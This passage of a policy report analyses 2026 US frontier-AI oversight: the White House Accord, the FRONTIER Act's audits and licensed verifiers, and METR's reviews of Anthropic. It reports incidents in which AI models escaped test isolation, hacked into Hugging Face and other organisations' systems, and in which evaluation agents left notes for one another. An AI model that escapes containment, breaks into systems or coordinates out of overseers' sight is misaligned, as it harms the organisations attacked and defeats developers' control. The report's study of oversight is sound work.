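A review before release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an account that Nolan summarises, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The government would not have caught this by examining a nearly finished model a month before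 release.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, describes a related problem, which it calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". The export controls applied to Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the company's foreign employees could have freely used a stronger successor that the government knew little about. The institute proposes to cover any system, at any stage of development, that the classified benchmark shows to be at least as capable as a company's best. The order already lets developers ask about unfinished models. The proposal would make more difference if the government also required them to ask, which would need authority from outside the order.

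Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend. A check before release matters more for them because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. That is true, since Chinese developers have little reason to submit anything, but it does not explain why the framework should exclude an American company with an open model.

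The exclusion may also affect competition, though people in the industry disagree about who would benefit. Some expect open developers to gain because they face fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the policy could help Chinese open-source companies.

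### Proposals for outside assessors and published criteria

The NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important type of attack, no model would be tested for it. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed involving federally funded research and development centres, which are research organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. They include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

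Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate some of these centres as assessors, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service's security before officials authorise it. The centres already have secure buildings and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

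That would make the assessors independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. A centre might hesitate to call its main customer's benchmark poor. Still, a second team could find technical errors the NSA missed, and the federation is probably right that the extra cost would be manageable. The extra time is a bigger concern if the assessors have to finish within the same 30 days.

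Representative Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", and the FRONTIER Act would put it in the Commerce Department. A civilian agency could explain its decisions more openly, but it would still need classified tests and the NSA's hacking expertise.

There are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a model a month early can repair flaws that a rival bank does not yet know about, and a security company with early access can sell services that its competitors cannot match. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but with a secret list the public could not find out. RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly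 objects in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that a small group increasingly decides who may use frontier models, on terms that others cannot see.

The federation proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, a company might qualify if it supplies electricity to more than a million people and has staff able to repair its own software. Officials would still have to choose among the organisations that qualify, so favouritism would remain possible, but a utility that met the criteria and got no access could at least ask why.

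## Voluntary company commitments at the White House

Developers that give the government early access to a model still decide how to control it while they build it. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during this work and to let outsiders check how well they do so. The Accord is not legally binding, so its effect depends on the companies having other reasons to keep these promises.

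### How a promise can work without a penalty

One reason is publicity. Once a company has publicly promised to test its models, journalists and rivals can check whether it does, and an employee who sees a skipped test can cite the promise. This works best when outsiders can easily tell whether the company has kept its word. A promise to publish a report by March is easier to check than a promise of "robust" controls.

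Customers can also consider a company's promises when deciding what to buy. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could ask each developer for its auditor's report and reject a chatbot whose developer has none. A federal agency could write the promise into a contract, which would make it binding for that purchase.

Companies may also keep their promises to avoid a stricter law, but the threat of one is currently weak. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the unveiling, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

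A false promise can be illegal even if it was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. For example, it could bring a case against a developer that told customers an outside auditor had checked its models when it had never hired one. But the process is slow, and a first offence usually leads to an order without a fine. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy, and Facebook agreed to an order to stop. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after the FTC accused it of breaking that order.

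Securities law gives investors similar protection. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that told shareholders it had the Accord's controls in place could face lawsuits if the claim was materially untrue.

### The Accord's four layers

Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the Accord, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding". He published it on Truth Social, his social network, as one page of text and one page of signatures.

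The text has its own title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes or paraphrases most of it. It sets out four layers of "controls and audits" that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
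2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills inside a sealed network. The developer's controls would include software that blocks the model from the internet and raises an alarm if it gets out. The internal team might deliberately open a path and find that engineers took six hours to notice the alarm. The auditor would read the team's records and repeat the test after the problem was fixed. The board committee would get reports from both and could ask why nobody was on duty.

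This is close to what has gone wrong in practice. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. OpenAI therefore had the right kind of control, but it failed. Mascellino adds that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident. The Accord's wording on unintended hacking and its reference to alignment make it broader than Executive Order 14409, because they cover the loss of human control, which the order leaves out.

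The structure resembles financial oversight at a large company listed on an American stock exchange, which has staff who control its spending, internal auditors who check them, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Financial oversight, though, is backed by law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the committee's members must be independent, a federal board inspects the accounting firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

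### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord names no one outside the companies to judge whether they have complied. It also sets no deadline for putting the four layers in place, so a company that has done nothing can say it is still working on them.

The audit reports go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them or send them to the government. Customers who cannot read an audit have only the company's account of the results, although the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

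The signatories did not specify which models count as frontier models or what makes an auditor independent. A small testing firm that earned 80 per cent of its income from one developer might hesitate to criticise it. Board members can have the same problem. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him, including those on an independent committee.

The Accord also sets no level of risk at which a company must delay a release. Companies should fix the problems they find, but they could release a model before doing so. That would be a serious mistake with an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall.

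Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, although both build their own models and made commitments to the White House in 2023.

### The order that renamed AI

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also asked Congress to write the new term into law. The laws behind NIST's work and the agency inventories still refer to artificial intelligence, and only Congress can amend them.

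The new name can mislead readers because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. In the Accord's title, the word refers broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and the signatories' promises are not limited to future systems.

### The commitments of July 2023

The Accord had a predecessor under Biden. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that it had secured voluntary commitments from seven American companies, meant to ensure that their products were safe before release (Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023)). The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Of the six companies in the Accord,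 only xAI had not signed in 2023.

The earlier document had eight commitments. They covered more subjects than the Accord does, but had less on how a company should check itself.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Check on the company's own controls | None | Internal team and outside auditor |
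| Board oversight | None | Independent committee |
| Protection of model weights | Investment in security against hackers and insiders | None |
| Publication | Reports on each major model's abilities, limits and suitable uses | None |
| Sharing of information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings between the companies |
| AI-made images and sound | Watermarks or other ways to identify them | None |
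| Research | Work on risks to society, and on uses such as medicine and climate | None |

The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms the commitments remain in effect. They also influenced policy for a time. Three months after the first companies promised to red-team their models, Biden ordered the largest developers to report the results of such tests.

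In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. Neglecting this commitment is dangerous because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals.

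The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its model weights well but score zero because it disclosed nothing about its security, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Another could get credit for describing security measures that worked badly. Some of the 16 companies mainly build products on other developers' models, so commitments written for frontier developers fit them poorly. The companies were scored only after signing, so the scores cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

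Even so, the gap between OpenAI and the average is strong evidence that companies making the same promise do very different amounts to show they have kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify. The Accord contains no promise to publish anything, so anyone repeating the study on its four layers would probably have less to score.

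### The Super Intelligence Force

When he announced the Accord, Trump also told reporters that the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and that he would soon name an "AI czar", according to Deutscher. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) adds FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

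Trump assigned the Force to coordinate federal work on AI, so that the United States keeps its lead and the technology improves Americans' lives. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its first report is due after 120 days, on 1 February 2027. As reported, its charter does not include reviewing models before release or checking whether companies keep to the Accord.

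The Force has no legal power over companies, but some members do through their own offices. Ferguson's commission could pursue a company that lied about its audits, and Michael can influence what the Pentagon asks of its suppliers. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how the government supervises outside auditors.

In early December the Force turned to the Accord's third layer and gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This adds one of the deadlines that the Accord lacked, but it covers only hiring, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December and not produce an audit for months. The deadline also suggests that some developers still had no such auditor two months after the Accord was signed.

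### Evidence that the signatories have complied

As of early December 2026, no signatory appears to have published a report showing that all four layers were in place and working. Deutscher wrote a day after the signing that the six companies already followed several of the practices. This reflects well on the companies, but it means those practices cannot be credited to the Accord. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed show that companies sometimes admit failures when no law requires it, but not whether the controls have improved since.

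A company could provide better evidence without helping attackers by naming its auditor, saying which systems the auditor was allowed to examine, and publishing how many serious problems the auditor found and how many have been fixed. Customers would learn a good deal from a report that an auditor found 12 serious problems and the company fixed nine within three months, even if the report didn't describe the problems in detail.

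### Whether to start with commitments

Commitments are much quicker to make than laws. Six rivals who disagree about the dangers of AI signed the Accord on the same day, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, will probably lapse in January. Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

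Voluntary commitments are also easier to change than laws. The six companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. A law written for chatbots in 2023 might have paid little attention to models that break out of a test network, which had become an urgent problem by 2026. The methods for auditing developers are also new. Deutscher mentions one standard, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025 after consulting AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. If one developer used that standard and another let its auditor attack its systems directly, Congress could later require whichever method found more problems. But Congress can compare the methods only if the companies share their results, which the Accord does not ask them to do.

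The main argument against relying on voluntary commitments is that they can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose a thorough audit delays a new model by four weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer $50 million in sales. The developer loses $200 million, and some of its customers may go to a rival that skipped the audit. If every developer had to wait, none would lose customers to a less careful one. Companies cannot easily agree among themselves to delay their products, because such an agreement could break antitrust law. They also face intense financial pressure. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

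A voluntary pact can also delay a law by making one seem unnecessary. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thinks he treated the matter as settled. Amodei, who also signed the pact, told reporters it was only "a start". The text supports Amodei's view, since the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". But they set no date for doing so and no test of whether the voluntary approach has failed, so a company that prefers to wait can always say it is too early for a law.

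The case for voluntary commitments is therefore good if they are short-term and companies publish what they find, but poor if they continue indefinitely without publication. A company that keeps its promises under the Accord would also lose little from a law requiring the same audits of its rivals.

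## Safety frameworks and independent audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of what the Accord's signatories promised into federal law, including the outside audits.

### From the June draft to the November revisions

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It would have required developers of frontier models to publish information about their models, get an outside audit and not retaliate against whistleblowers. IAPP notes that the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring independent audits, a requirement the federal draft would have greatly expanded.

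Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed the auditors, which the sponsors call independent verification organisations. According to the sponsors' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, every large developer would have needed an auditor to check that its safety framework was adequate and that the developer followed it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would have been twice a year.

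On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The bill splits the auditor's work in two. Large developers would need a yearly check that they follow their frameworks, and very large ones would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions are adequate. The bill would give supervision to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security instead of CAISI.

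LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees but no further action by early September. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a co-sponsor, had hoped a committee would amend and vote on the bill that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

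On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions that mainly concern the independence of the checks. They would guarantee access for evaluators, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

### Writing and following a safety framework

Suppose the next Congress enacted the July text on 1 March 2027. Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, has had $9 billion in revenue and spent $14 billion on AI over the past three years, so it is in the highest tier and must meet every duty in the bill.

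By 28 August 2027, the under secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. By 1 March 2028, Larkspur would have to publish a framework that covers all its frontier models and explains:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
- how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
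- how outsiders check the risk and the safeguards;
- how it protects model weights from theft or tampering;
- how it responds to safety incidents, and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour: providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of the model's developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

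The bill would give Larkspur a federal duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires this of large frontier developers, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for those that do not follow their frameworks. A legal duty to comply gives the developer's lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. They might replace "We will test every model for help with biological weapons before release", which is easy to break, with "we will consider appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to break. The minimum requirements would have to prevent this, and the bill leaves most of their detail to the under secretary.

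Larkspur could also change the rules as it went along. It would have 30 days after any significant change to justify it publicly. It could weaken a rule on 1 May, release a model under the weaker rule on 2 May and publish its reasons on 31 May. Requiring notice before the change would solve this with little extra work.

### Risk assessments and model cards

Larkspur would have to assess each frontier model against the thresholds in its safety framework. One threshold might require tighter controls for any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than 3 of 20 attempts. If a new model succeeded 5 times, Larkspur would have to add the controls before release and check that they worked.

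The duty covers models that the company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the under secretary, Larkspur would send the government a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. Officials would learn about a powerful model even if Larkspur was using it only for its own research and had no plans to sell it.

Larkspur would also have to publish a report when it releases or substantially modifies a model. The bill calls this a transparency report, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* calls it a model card. The requirement applies to frontier developers of every size. The card gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of its risk assessments, and how far outsiders took part in them. Releasing a model's weights or letting customers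 fine-tune it can count as a substantial modification if it calls for a new risk assessment. For a confidential release, such as one to a defence agency, the developer could send the card to the under secretary and publish it later.

A developer must not knowingly put false or misleading statements in a model card, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. The ban does not mention safety frameworks or the quarterly summaries. A general criminal law against lying to federal agencies would cover the summaries, but not a misleading framework that the developer only posted on its website.

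### How an audit differs from a model test

Unlike a test of a model's behavior, an audit examines the company that developed the model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of tasks, including one on open-ended research (METR, 2026). For the rest of the evaluation, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

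That work can give a reasonable idea of how good Mythos 5.1 is at AI research. It was not designed to show whether Anthropic's managers have ever overruled a safety warning, or whether the staff who guard the model's weights follow their own procedures. An auditor would need emails, meeting records and interviews to establish those things, and might never have to use the model.

Before the bill existed, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) set out the main choices in designing such an audit: who does the review, what information the reviewer can use, how to judge compliance and how much to disclose. Homewood and colleagues expected reviews to improve compliance but also to cost money and create a risk of leaks. The value of the FRONTIER Act's audits would depend on the same design choices.

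### The yearly audit and the licensed verifier

By 1 March 2028, and every year after, Larkspur would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had substantially complied with its framework. The auditor would describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor would sign the report.

The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit. Larkspur's framework would be due the same day as its first audit contract, so the auditor would at first have little conduct to examine.

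The licensed verifier has a harder job because it must judge whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. If Larkspur promised in its framework to run a single test for biological risk, and ran it, the yearly auditor could report full compliance, but the verifier could object that one test is far too few.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and present an adequate plan for its assessments. It would lose the licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

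The verifier would report at least every six months, to Larkspur and the under secretary at the same time, so Larkspur could not ask for changes before the government saw the report. If a report arrived on 1 June, Larkspur would have until 15 June to tell the verifier how it would respond to the findings. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate, and the under secretary would receive the main findings and the opinion by 1 July. If new information undermined an earlier report, the verifier would have to submit a supplement within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

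Larkspur would have to respond to the recommendations, but the bill does not directly require it to carry them out. The under secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then restrict the model.

The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client, and would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If that first licence came on 1 December 2027, Larkspur would have until 1 December 2028 to hire a verifier, and its first report might not arrive until 1 June 2029, 27 months after the bill became law.

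### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The November revisions would change Larkspur's position on three points:

| Step | July text | November revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an evaluator | Larkspur chooses a licensed verifier and hires it | The government assigns the evaluator |
| Opening its records | Larkspur must provide what is "reasonably necessary", under its own security rules | The evaluator has guaranteed access |
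| Answering to the government | Larkspur reports to an under secretary of commerce | The Commerce Department has an Office of AI Security for the work |

To limit bias, the July text bars a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But Larkspur could still replace an auditor that criticised it with a more agreeable one the next year, and the auditor would know this when writing its report. The problem is worse for verifiers, because only a few companies would be large enough to need one, so each client would matter more.

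The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

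The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Measuring a chimney's emissions is also much simpler than judging an AI company. Even so, the experiment strongly supports the November proposal, particularly if the government also controls the auditors' pay and has someone repeat part of their work. The July text would allow such repeat checks, since it lets the under secretary order extra assessments to check earlier findings.

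If the government assigned evaluators, an administration could send a strict one to a company it disliked and a lenient one to a company it favoured. Choosing randomly among qualified evaluators would largely prevent this.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor's findings depend on who selects the evidence. Suppose Larkspur skipped a required safety review for 5 of the 100 model versions it used in a year. An auditor who checks the files for 20 randomly chosen versions has about a 32 per cent chance of missing all five. If Larkspur chooses the 20 versions, it can leave out all five.

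The July text gives auditors and verifiers timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Larkspur could still restrict the yearly auditor's note-taking and let it read documents only on Larkspur's premises. It could also argue that the auditor did not need a particular log. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access, so officials would at least know about the dispute. A firm guarantee of access, as Trahan proposed in November, would help most if it took decisions about access away from the developer.

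METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn with good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

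METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, which matters because a company whose models improve very quickly may have less time to make each one safe. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though this estimate is rough. Anthropic's own index of test scores was rising 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

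Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private views. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would probably have assumed a figure well below 1.97.

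In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This review is closer to an audit than the estimate of research speed is, because METR checked Anthropic's claims against the company's own evidence.

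METR had also criticized Anthropic earlier, in a May 2026 review of the company's February report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer invited by a company can therefore still disagree with it publicly. But METR was unpaid and Anthropic was willing to be reviewed, and neither would necessarily be true in a compulsory system. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

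More demanding methods would take more people. METR's project took about 27 person-weeks to answer one main question at one company. If five companies each needed answers to four such questions twice a year, verifiers would need about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or roughly 23 experts working full time. The industry could afford this, but it may be hard to find 23 suitable people whose income does not depend on an AI company.

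*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. The July text would put large developers near the lower end and move the very largest towards continuous checks. It would not require either group to undergo an audit that could withstand a determined attempt to deceive the auditor.

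### What standard the verifier applies

The verifier must decide whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Trahan's office (2026) published the June draft with the same basic test. In simple form, a model passes if

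expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe

Suppose Larkspur's model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 2 per cent. A verifier who estimated 1 per cent would approve the safeguards, and one who estimated 3 per cent would reject them. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities accurately enough to say which verifier is right.

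The test also lets a more profitable model carry more risk. If Larkspur expected $40 billion of benefits, the same model could pass with an almost 4 per cent probability of catastrophe. Larkspur and its customers would get most of the benefits, while people who had never used the model could suffer the harm. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this, although it would also depend on uncertain estimates. In practice, verifiers will probably rely on simpler standards, such as whether a model can get past certain safeguards. The under secretary could set these as minimum requirements for assessments.

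### Who sees the results

Larkspur would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit and assessment report within 30 days of receiving it. It could remove information to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would have to describe what it had removed and why.

Redactions can leave the public with little of the evidence behind an audit. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it described the important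 ones as far as it could.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a company's rivals would be interested in how it speeds up its research. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they cannot examine it.

The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily have given the public more of METR's evidence, since much of it might count as trade secrets. But under the July text, the under secretary and the attorney general could have requested a verifier's full report and supporting material. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the under secretary would have had 30 days to decide whether it was justified. This is a reasonable compromise, because officials can check the work without helping competitors.

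The rules on the yearly audit are less clear. Under one clause, the under secretary gets a redacted report, but another requires developers to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. The attorney general gets only the redacted audit. The sponsors should make the two sets of rules match.

### Penalties, registration and money

A developer that broke the rules on frameworks, audits or model cards would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. If Larkspur published its framework 100 days late, it could owe up to $100 million. The attorney general, or any state attorney general who had opted in to the system, could sue and could also ask a court to order compliance. Such orders matter because some violations would be profitable even after the penalty. A company that earned $50 million a week from a new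 model could pay $7 million a week for a single continuing violation and still gain.

Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work if one mistake could make them liable for billions of dollars. But a verifier would lose at most its licence for carelessness, however serious.

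Large developers would also have to register every year, naming their offices, contacts and major owners. A private company would list everyone who had owned at least 5 per cent of it at any time in the past five years. The under secretary would publish the register without the contact details. A company that failed to register could not lawfully develop or operate frontier models and would owe $10,000 a day.

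Registration fees would cover only the register. None of the nine sections in the summary from Rep. Trahan's office would fund the licensing of verifiers or the review of their reports. The November revisions would give this work to a permanent Office of AI Security, but the office would still need money from Congress. Without money for experts, an agency would struggle to tell good assessments from bad ones.

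### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Industry is most concerned about cost for smaller developers, which have fewer people to write reports and deal with auditors. The Office of Rep. Obernolte responded in a statement that the bill "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates" because the duties depend on AI spending. That reply is mostly convincing. A company at the bottom of the large tier has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, so an audit that cost $5 million a year would add 1.5 per cent to its average annual AI spending. OpenAI, which would probably have the heaviest duties, supports the bill's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It would also benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its largest rivals.

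Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little, while Trahan argued that it "establishes real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems". A wider group supported the July bill, and Trahan's office collected their statements in Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. They include the auditing institute AVERI, which still wants changes. The July text's most serious weakness was that it let developers choose their own verifiers, and Trahan's November revisions address this better than her defence of the June draft did.

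The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Much of the wider opposition concerned the draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, replied in July that he had backed the draft "so we could develop a better bill", according to Capitol Releases. By then, the sponsors had narrowed the ban to the catastrophic risks the bill addresses. Trahan's office says this resolved the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now supports the bill.

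Labour unions also opposed the June draft. Trahan replied that it "protects workers", Roll Call reported. But the July bill carries over only one part of the draft, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* notes, and omits the workforce title. The summary of the July bill also lists no whistleblower protections, which weakens both the audits and workers' position. Larkspur would have to let auditors interview its engineers, but an engineer who told them about a skipped safety test would have to rely on other laws for protection against being fired.

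## Reporting safety incidents to the government

Auditors examine a developer only at intervals, and testers look only for the dangers they have thought of. Officials can learn from incident reports what both missed. For example, if a model passes every containment test and then gets onto the internet, the tests were not good enough, and the government should know that before it relies on them again.

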